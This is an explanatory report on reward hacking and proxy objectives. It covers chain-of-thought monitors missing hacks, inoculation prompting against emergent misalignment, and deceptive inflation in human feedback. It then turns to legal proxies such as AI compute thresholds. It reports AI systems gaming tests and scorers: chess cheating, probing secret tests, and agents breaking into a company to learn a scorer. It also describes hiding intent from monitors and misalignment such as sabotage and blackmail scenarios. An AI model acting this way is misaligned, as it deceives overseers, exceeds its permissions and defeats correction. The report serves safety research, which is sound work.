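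*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. In the √a + √b example, suppose the base policy allocates 16, 25 or 36 units to a equally often, for an average true value of 13.6. An agent that allocates 64 units to a has gone past the best point, but this does not count as hacking because its true value of 14 is still higher than the base policy's. Allocating all 100 units to a does count, because the true value falls to 10.

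Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on what a new policy gains. Let ΔP be its gain in proxy reward over the base policy and ΔT its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

ΔT ≥ (ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy did rarely. The formula works because the proxy is partly true reward and partly something unrelated to it. A given change in behaviour can inflate the unrelated part only so much, and any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

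Suppose r is 0.8. If a policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward with χ² = 1, its true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If it needs χ² = 4 to achieve the same proxy gain, the lower limit is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty based on χ² during training, which is called regularisation.

They tested penalties in five environments, including the four below. The figures are true rewards, and higher (less negative) is better.

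| Environment | Base policy | Proxy only | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time, while adding the penalty always did better. Training with the penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin simulations, and about 11 percent in the pandemic simulation. The pandemic proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions, and although a penalty can prevent a policy from exploiting such an omission, it does not add the missing cost to the objective.

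Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty on how far a model's word choices move from an earlier version's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can fail on longer tasks because small changes in action add up. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step to save money left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply their penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions.

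The results in the table use the penalty strength that worked best for each environment. A developer who could not measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. The formula suggests a value, but that value depends on r. Unlike the tail of a discrepancy, r concerns ordinary behaviour, so people could estimate it by judging a sample of familiar cases, without writing down a formula for what they want. A small sample might still miss rare cases in which the proxy is badly wrong. The theorem also does not guarantee that improvement is possible. If the base policy is poor, staying close to it may rule out the best behaviour as well as the worst.

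Later work relaxes the reliance on one fixed proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training a policy against a whole set of plausible proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. (Inverse reward design instead uses the proxy as a clue to what its designer wanted.)

### Pressure on the scorer

In these simulations, the policies exploited what the proxy failed to measure without tampering with the process that produced the score. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that later systems might be able to, and that their curves might then no longer hold.

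More recent systems do target the process. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a chess program. When the models concluded that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. GPT-5.6 Sol's probing of secret tests is another example. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation appeared to do so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

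*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which measures this tendency directly. The benchmark's programming tasks have tests that contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule. A perfect score would normally indicate skill, but here it means the agent cheated.

Repairing the scorer after each exploit helps, but the next round of training optimises against the repaired version. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats this cycle of repair and adaptation as part of reward hacking. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes reward hacking as a property of the evaluator rather than the agents, since the same agents would behave differently under a better evaluator. On this view, an overseer can fix the scorer without first settling whether an agent meant to cheat.

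The scorer often includes people, whose ratings train the reward model and who decide when to change it. *The Veto Variable* infers from the 2022 curves that the easiest way for a capable optimiser to score highly may be to act on those people, for instance by influencing their judgement. This inference goes beyond what Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested, because both of their scorers were models.

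## How the mismatch reaches monitors and human evaluators

Developers cannot make every reward exact, so they also rely on automated monitors and human evaluators to catch the behaviour that a faulty reward encourages. But the same fault can mislead both. A monitor usually compares a model's reasoning with its instructions, but a model can learn to break an instruction while still reasoning about how to follow it. Human evaluators rate what they can see, so training on their ratings favours whatever looks good to them.

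### A monitor that knows only the instructions

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict misbehaviour from what it is allowed to read, such as the chain of thought. Earlier researchers had found that monitorability can fall when developers train a model against a monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt changed only the reward for the final output, without training against a monitor.

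They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. For each of three tasks, they trained a control copy of each model on a reward that matched the stated intent and a misaligned copy on a reward that did not. Both copies received the same prompts.

| Task | Stated intent | Control copy's reward favours | Misaligned copy's reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer in at most N words | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit |
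| Judging | Judge two answers fairly | Scoring both answers equally | Giving 0.9 of the score to Gemini's answer |
| Coding | Write code that passes every test | Passing all ten tests | Passing some tests and failing others |

The word limit ranged from 909 to 1,472 words, depending on the model. Before training, about nine in ten of each model's answers fell within its limit. The judging task compared an answer from Google's Gemini with one from Anthropic's Claude. People had liked the two equally, so an even split counted as fair.

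An output counted as hacking if it scored higher on the misspecified reward than on the true one. A program could check this without the judgement METR's reviewers need to decide which runs count as cheating.

The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the stated intent, the prompt and the chain of thought, but not the final output. It had to decide whether the model was pursuing the stated intent. Yan and Hewitt graded the monitor with two scores, each from 0 to 1. The reward-intent score is the proportion of the misaligned copy's runs that the monitor flags, multiplied by the proportion of the control's runs that it does not flag. A monitor that flags every run or no runs therefore scores 0.

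The intervention score is based on individual hacks, so it penalises the monitor for flagging a misaligned copy whose output is harmless. It also accounts for hacks that would have occurred without the misspecified reward. On the coding task, gpt-oss-20b hacked in 67 percent of runs after training on the misspecified reward and in 15 percent after training on the true one. The misspecified reward accounts for the difference of 52 percentage points, or 78 percent of the hacks, so a monitor that catches 78 percent receives the maximum detection score.

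On average, the misaligned copies hacked 87 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the controls. The monitor flagged only 18 percent of the hacking runs. Its intervention score averaged 0.13 and its reward-intent score 0.17, and neither exceeded 0.34 for any model on any task.

In the length task, misaligned copies sometimes wrote three times the permitted number of words, even though their reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit. The monitor found that the reasoning matched the stated intent and did not flag the answers. In the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer. Detection in the coding task depended on whether the reasoning contained a draft of the program that the monitor could check. In some runs, the reasoning had shrunk to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.6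 Luna raised the scores by about 0.1 on average, but the new monitor caught no more hacks in the judging task.

Yan and Hewitt also gave the misaligned copies' reasoning to the original, untrained models and had them write the answers. In the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit about 90 percent of the time. The reasoning led to overlong answers, often because it listed many topics to cover, but it contained no stated aim of exceeding the limit.

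A word count would have caught every hack in the length task. The low scores therefore matter most for work whose results are hard to check, where an overseer has more reason to rely on the reasoning. The coding reward is also more perverse than an incomplete test suite, because it gave nothing for a correct program, which incomplete tests would still reward.

To test whether such direct contradictions caused the problem, Yan and Hewitt repeated the length task without stating the limit in the prompt. The average intervention score fell from 0.21 to 0.19 and the reward-intent score from 0.32 to 0.23. Both scores rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning listed more topics and so gave the monitor evidence that the answer would be long, but fell for the other two models. Monitorability can therefore be low even when the prompt and the reward do not openly conflict, although this evidence comes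 from only one task.

### Training a model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt propose reward description training as a remedy. They observed that the models reasoned mainly about what was in their prompts, so if the prompt described the real reward, the models might mention it in their reasoning too. A developer who doesn't know what really earns a high reward can infer it from which outputs scored well.

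The method begins with an ordinary training run, during which the developer regularly saves the model's answers to 50 prompts and their rewards. A language model then reads answers to the five prompts whose rewards varied most and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer puts each description in the prompt of an untrained model and keeps the description that raises that model's reward most. For the judging task, one description Yan and Hewitt obtained was "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality."

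Next, the developer trains the original model again, including the description in the prompt for half of its attempts. The developer leaves the description out of every prompt when computing the training update, so the model learns to mention the reward in its reasoning even when the prompt does not. Because only half of the attempts are made with the description, some mention the reward and others don't, and training can reinforce the difference.

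After reward description training, the monitor's detection rate rose from 0.18 to 0.85, and one model's reasoning in the coding task included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution". The table gives averages across the three models before and after this training.

| Task | Hack rate | Intervention score | Reward-intent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
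| Judging | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All tasks | 0.87 → 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The hacking mostly continued, and nearly all of the fall in the average hack rate came from gpt-oss-120b in the length task, where the rate dropped from 1.00 to 0.45. The gain in the coding task's intervention score was small partly because of the labels. A misaligned copy that tried to write a faulty program and failed all ten tests did not count as hacking, so the monitor's score fell when it recognised the attempt.

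The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the judging task, where one inferred description of the true reward was that it favoured a result "as close as possible to an exact tie", regardless of the answers' quality. Models trained with such descriptions repeated them in their reasoning, and the monitor flagged them for not judging fairly. Yan and Hewitt count these flags as errors, but they had some justification. Because people had liked the two answers in each pair equally, a model could earn the full "true" reward by always splitting the score evenly, without reading either answer. That reward was also a proxy for fairness, and it worked only on this selection of answers.

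The method requires two full training runs. Each faulty reward in the experiment had one consistent bias that a sentence could describe, and a large collection of training tasks with many different faults would be harder to summarise. Where the description is accurate, a developer could also compare it with the stated intent and correct the reward without a monitor.

### Changing what the prompt permits

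Reward description training changes the prompt to match the reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic had already changed training prompts for a different purpose, to limit what else a model learns when it learns to hack. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. This spread from a narrow fault is called emergent misalignment. When the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, models still hacked but the wider misbehaviour did not follow.

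The usual explanation is that the prompt changes what the hack implies about the model. An untrustworthy assistant would break a rule to pass a test, and training may strengthen that character in general. If the prompt permits the hack, a well-behaved assistant could do the same thing.

Jose and Stastny independently tested inoculation prompting on Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on 103 programming problems in the style of ImpossibleBench, where passing requires a hack. They measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures from automated audits and two invented scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague.

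Each condition had five training runs. Without inoculation, the models that learned to hack had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Other runs used an inoculation prompt with wording such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also sought the same protection by changing the model's beliefs before training. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix vulnerabilities. Afterwards, the model described hacking favourably and maintained this view in debates. But once it had learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, higher than in any run without the documents or the prompt. The model's stated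 views had poor predictive validity, since an overseer who relied on them would have expected the opposite result. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misbehaviour, but they did not establish the mechanism, and they tested only one model in one training environment.

Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's results had mixed outcomes. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) worked with openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models learned to hack consistently but became more broadly misaligned only in some runs. Average misalignment was highest when a prompt asked the model to hack, the reverse of Anthropic's finding, but the rates were mostly low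 and too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Permission in the prompt can also make misbehaviour depend on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked in nearly every training run that included an inoculation prompt, and almost never after the researchers removed it. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models could still give misaligned answers when a later prompt resembled the training prompt, even if the later prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

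Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the prompt also asked for answers in the format of a piece of code, the rate was 22.3 percent. An evaluator who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the model was safe. These experiments used small-scale training on example answers, so the rates may not carry over to a commercial model. The results still show why a test needs to include contexts that resemble the training data.

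### What a human evaluator can see

Yan and Hewitt's monitor read the reasoning but never saw the result. People who evaluate AI systems often have an incomplete view too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved, which rewarded the wrong behaviour. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overestimate the quality of answers and programs.

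In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a system to do what people rate highly. The standard method assumes that each rating applies to what the system actually did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when people instead rate what they believe it did.

Suppose an AI agent backs up a user's files. A good backup is worth 10 to the user, and an empty one is worth −30 because the user will rely on it. The log reads "backup finished" in both cases. The evaluator believes that 80 percent of backups with this log are good, and so gives it a rating of

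0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2.

The standard method assigns a value of 2 to both kinds of backup. If an empty backup finishes slightly sooner, and the evaluator likes the speed without asking why, the agent learns to make empty backups. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's rating rises and the evaluator overestimates its work by a larger amount. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

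An evaluator's doubts can also distort training. Suppose the agent can attach a long report that proves the backup is good, but reading it reduces the value to the user by 3. With the report, the rating rises from 2 to 7, although the true value falls from 10 to 7. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

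They prove that two faults, deceptive inflation and overjustification, cover all the cases in which ratings favour the wrong policy, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. If none of the policies that people rate highest is truly best, each of those policies shows at least one of the two faults compared with any of the best ones.

### When ratings reveal what people value

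A learning system that knew the evaluator's beliefs could interpret the rating more carefully. Let a be the value of a good backup and b the value of an empty one. The rating then means that

0.8a + 0.2b = 2.

The true values, 10 and −30, satisfy this equation, but so do 2 and 2, or −5 and 30. More ratings of the same log would only repeat the equation. A system that used −5 and 30 would make empty backups on purpose, which is worse than treating the two outcomes as equal. Lang and colleagues give a similar example, in which some values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than the standard method does.

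Watching an attempt to restore the files can resolve the ambiguity. If the evaluator sees the attempt fail, they know that the backup is empty and rate it −30. The system can then calculate that b = −30 and a = (2 + 6) / 0.8 = 10. It can learn to prefer good backups even though the evaluator still can't distinguish them from empty ones by reading the log.

Lang and Forré give a general condition for when this is possible. They assume that people judge events by their features, such as whether the files are safe, and not by every detail. Let λ(ξ) list how strongly each feature is present in a course of events ξ, let ε(o) list how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after observing o, and let R list how much they value each feature. Then

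G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R and G_O(o) = ε(o) · R,

where G is the true value, G_O is the rating, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The system knows λ, ε and the ratings, and has to infer G.

Ambiguity remains if some change to R would leave every rating the same but alter the true value of something that could happen. With only the log to go on, lowering a by 1 and raising b by 4 is such a change, because −0.8 + 0.8 = 0. There is no ambiguity if every λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs ε(o). With the features "saved" and "empty", the log gives the beliefs (0.8, 0.2) and the failed restore gives (0, 1). A good backup is

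(1, 0) = 1.25 × (0.8, 0.2) − 0.25 × (0, 1),

and applying the same weights to the ratings recovers its value: 1.25 × 2 − 0.25 × (−30) = 10.

Prior information about people's values can replace an observation. If the system started with the information that an empty backup is three times as bad as a good one is good, then b = −3a, and the log's rating alone would give a = 10.

Evaluators can miss problems even when they are shown everything. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person reads all of a program's code but misses a security vulnerability. If they never notice one in any program, their ratings contain no information about how much they mind vulnerabilities, and a system could infer that they like vulnerabilities. Adding a program whose vulnerability they do notice resolves this, even if they still miss the first. But the system needs a correct model of which vulnerability the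 person missed. That model is a domain assumption about the evaluator, and it can be false in the same way as an assumption about a turnstile's barrier.

The evidence that this works comes from simulations. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of a software-installation task with artificial evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. The standard method never found the best policy. A method that accounted for the evaluators' beliefs found it in three of the four versions. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the ratings in that version still left some ambiguity.

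Real evaluators' beliefs differ, and nobody has a complete list of the features they care about. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. If the system in the backup example assumed 85 percent instead of 80, it would infer a value of about 7.6 instead of 10 for a good backup and would still rank it above an empty one.

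Lang and Forré show that the system can also use an inexact model of the evaluator, provided it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the correct model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large language models, but have not tested the idea. A model this flexible leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct one, so the system may need more varied observations, including some in which evaluators notice the faults they usually miss.

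## How legal rules govern by proxy

Lawmakers face the same problem as reward designers. They may want to prevent dangerous driving, but the police need something they can check. The statute therefore sets a proxy, such as a speed limit, and officers enforce it with a measurement, such as a radar reading.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) uses "governance misspecification" to describe what happens when a rule relies on a proxy and its effects, once officials and courts have interpreted and enforced it, do not achieve its purpose. In Ortega and Maini's vocabulary, the purpose is the ideal specification, the legal regime is the design specification, and interpretation and enforcement reveal what the rule does in practice.

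The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described two ways a rule can depart from its purpose. An overinclusive rule applies to cases that its purpose does not cover, and an underinclusive rule misses cases that its purpose does cover. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is both, because it penalises a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road and permits a reckless one doing 50 in fog. But it is much easier to follow and enforce consistently than "drive safely", and Schauer argues that this benefit often outweighs the errors.

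Sometimes a single phrase defeats a rule's purpose. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the ban did not cover a Soviet system whose missiles would leave their orbital path before completing a full circuit.

### The Audio Home Recording Act and the Rio

American record companies and makers of recording equipment had argued for years about whether people could legally copy music at home. Digital recording intensified the dispute because a digital copy of a copy sounds almost as good as the original, while each analogue copy adds hiss. Congress settled the dispute with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which let consumers copy music for private use but required companies that made or imported digital recorders to pay royalties and build in the Serial Copy Management System, which reads codes in a recording to prevent copies of copies. According to LawAI,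 Congress assumed that digital audio tape recorders would soon be common in homes.

These duties applied only to a "digital audio recording device", whose recording function had to be designed or marketed primarily for copying a "digital musical recording". Congress defined the latter term as an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them, such as a compact disc or a digital tape, and expressly excluded objects that contained computer programs.

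Diamond Multimedia's Rio was a portable player that held about an hour of music as MP3 files, which it could receive only from a personal computer. The record companies' trade association, the RIAA, sued to stop its sale because the player lacked the copy-control system and Diamond had paid no royalties.

In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999), the Ninth Circuit concluded that the Rio did not meet the Act's definition of a digital audio recording device. The judges reasoned that a computer's hard drive contains programs and databases as well as music, so it is not a digital musical recording, and a device that copies from it is not copying one. The Act also covered copies made from transmissions, such as radio broadcasts, but the Rio could copy only from a hard drive. The computer was not a digital audio recording device either, because copying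 music is not its primary purpose.

The lower court had objected that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, since any recorder could escape regulation if the music first passed through a computer. (LawAI attributes the phrase to the appeals court.) The Ninth Circuit replied that this might be true, but the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". Digital tape recorders never became common, and people began keeping music on computers. Within seven years after it passed, the Act no longer covered the kind of copying that was replacing tape, although courts could still apply its definitions exactly.

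LawAI blames Congress for writing detailed rules around one predicted technology. That diagnosis assumes the Act's purpose was to control serial copying, which a Senate report supports. But the Ninth Circuit identified the Act's main purpose as protecting personal use, and found the Rio entirely consistent with it. Diamond also produced an affidavit from a participant in the negotiations over the Act, who said computers were excluded as a compromise because the computer industry would otherwise have fought the whole bill. The gap may therefore have been part of what legislators agreed to. An AI developer can ask whoever wrote a reward function what they meant, but hundreds of legislators may have voted for the same words for different reasons.

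A broader definition would also have achieved less than LawAI suggests, because covering the Rio would have brought in royalties without reducing copying. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, so a Rio with the copy-control system would have treated every file as an original, and the system let people copy originals without limit. As sold, the Rio could not copy its files to another device.

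### Training compute as a proxy for danger

Lawmakers who want to regulate dangerous AI models need a test that officials can apply to a new model. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, from the EU's AI Act, sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. Regulators presume that a model above it has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which gives its provider additional duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and calls anyone who trains a model above it a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general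 business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, also use the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

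| Law | In force in late 2026? | Duties above the compute threshold | Further duties above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (10^25) | Yes | Those for models with systemic risk | No revenue test |
| California (10^26) | Yes | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
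| New York (10^26) | From 2027 | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents | As in California, plus a disclosure statement naming the company's owners |
| Illinois (10^26) | From 2027 | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but is below the threshold in all three states.

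In *California SB 53* (2025), the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, a category defined partly by revenue. New York's penalties for failing to publish or report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, also apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale could therefore train the world's most capable model and have reporting duties, but face none of these penalties for ignoring them.

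Revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. Laws use it partly to spare small companies and partly because of bargaining. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's law that applied to developers who had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, which is more closely connected to what they had built. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that, to address opponents' concerns, legislators had raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

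### How well compute tracks capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. A law with a training-compute threshold between the two would have regulated only the weaker model.

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. According to LawAI, training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. LawAI says computing power per dollar has roughly doubled every two years, so cheaper hardware explains only about a factor of four in that 200-fold fall. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement halves each year. In three years, a developer could build a model with that ability using 1.25 × 10^25 operations, far below the American threshold.

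Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer. The state definitions count the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but not the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A developer could therefore increase the computation per use tenfold without changing the model's legal status.

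Some dangerous models may need little compute. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The state laws have no such lower threshold and cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialised model for designing viruses could fall outside them however much compute it took.

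LawAI predicts that a fixed compute threshold will soon become overinclusive as well as underinclusive, but whether it covers too much depends on the rule's purpose. If lawmakers want to cover every model with some dangerous ability, a model above the threshold does not become safe because others catch up with it, although defences may improve in the meantime. California's legislators, however, said they wanted to track the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A fixed threshold will cover too many models for that purpose. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

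### The case for counting operations

The best argument for using compute as a proxy is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Capabilities can't be tested until a model exists, and by then someone may have stolen the model or begun using it inside the company. California's definition of a frontier developer accordingly includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to pass the compute threshold.

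Compute is also harder to dispute than capability. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it treated cheating. If a statute had set a limit of 100 hours, the developer and the regulator could each have cited a figure from the same evaluation to support its position. They can at least check a count of operations against records of the hardware and how long it ran.

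Even when operations can be counted exactly, people can disagree about which ones to include. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more. California's definition of a frontier model seems to add the two, for a total above the 10^26 threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used", and neither company has used 10^26. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, raises a similar question. According to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission includes the larger model's compute when deciding whether the small one is a general-purpose model. California's definition does not mention distillation, so a court might have to decide whether distillation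 is a "material modification" of the larger model.

These weaknesses matter less if compute is only a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. The EU comes closest to using it this way. A provider may contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk. Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists criteria for this decision, including the model's size, its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the number of registered end-users. Officials can therefore correct errors in both directions, but the rule loses some of the certainty that made compute attractive. Under the state laws, the threshold itself determines whether a model is covered.

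### Remedies in the current laws

LawAI recommends using fewer proxies where a rule can do without them. Where a rule needs a proxy, LawAI recommends that lawmakers state the rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and be able to update the proxy quickly. Current AI laws include some of these measures.

| Law | Stated purpose | Review of the definitions | Who can change the threshold |
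|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A recital on what the threshold should predict | "When necessary" | European Commission |
| California | Findings, plus an instruction to courts | Yearly recommendations, from 2027 | Legislature |
| New York | Findings | Yearly report with any recommended updates, from 2028 | Legislature |
| Illinois | No findings before the definitions | Yearly report with any recommended updates, from 2029 | Legislature |

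The EU's recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Reviewers can therefore check a threshold against a standard of predictive validity. California instructs courts to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. LawAI argues that even judges who normally follow a statute's wording strictly must obey such an instruction.

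The purpose clause's instruction to read the Act liberally would be useful in a dispute over "material modification", but it can do little about a number. A judge cannot read 10^26 as 5 × 10^25, so someone has to change a numerical threshold when it stops working.

The Commission can do this itself, by a delegated act, although the figure was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the Legislature must adopt. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly. LawAI also warns that agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality. To keep California's review from becoming one, the Legislature specified what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell early that a definition covers them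 and whether outsiders can verify it.

Updating a threshold quickly helps only while the proxy still measures something relevant. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by their theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the threshold six times between 1994 and 2000. By 2000 it was about 436 times its 1991 level, having doubled roughly once a year. By the late 1990s, however, buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. No threshold for a single machine could prevent that, but the government kept using the metric until 2006.

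Companies may also design products around a threshold. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply. The Commerce Department took a year to announce a rule that also covered the modified chips. LawAI cites this as a sign that agencies can update rules quickly, but Nvidia sold the modified chips in China in the meantime.

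All of the AI laws use proxies, but California's relies on them less once a company is covered. Large developers have to assess directly whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The compute threshold still limits who has to do this. If a developer's largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and helped someone release a pathogen that killed 60 people, the Act would not require the developer to report it. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

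## Why formalisation cannot close the gap completely

A legislature can amend a threshold that no longer works, and a developer can rewrite a reward that a model has exploited. Computer scientists, philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued that no number of such revisions will make a formal objective match its intended meaning exactly. Their arguments vary in strength, and some that look like theorems about meaning are about something else.

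### What a proof of correctness proves

On 5 October 1960, radar at an American early-warning station in Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon, and the station reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asks whether proving the station's software correct would have prevented the false alarm. At the time, many computer scientists hoped to replace testing with proof. *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985) describes a program as a mathematical object and calls debugging "a mathematical disgrace".

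Smith answers that a proof would not have helped. A proof of correctness shows that a program, which describes how to do something, agrees with a formal specification, which describes what the result should be. Both are formal descriptions, so Smith would rather call the proof one of "relative consistency".

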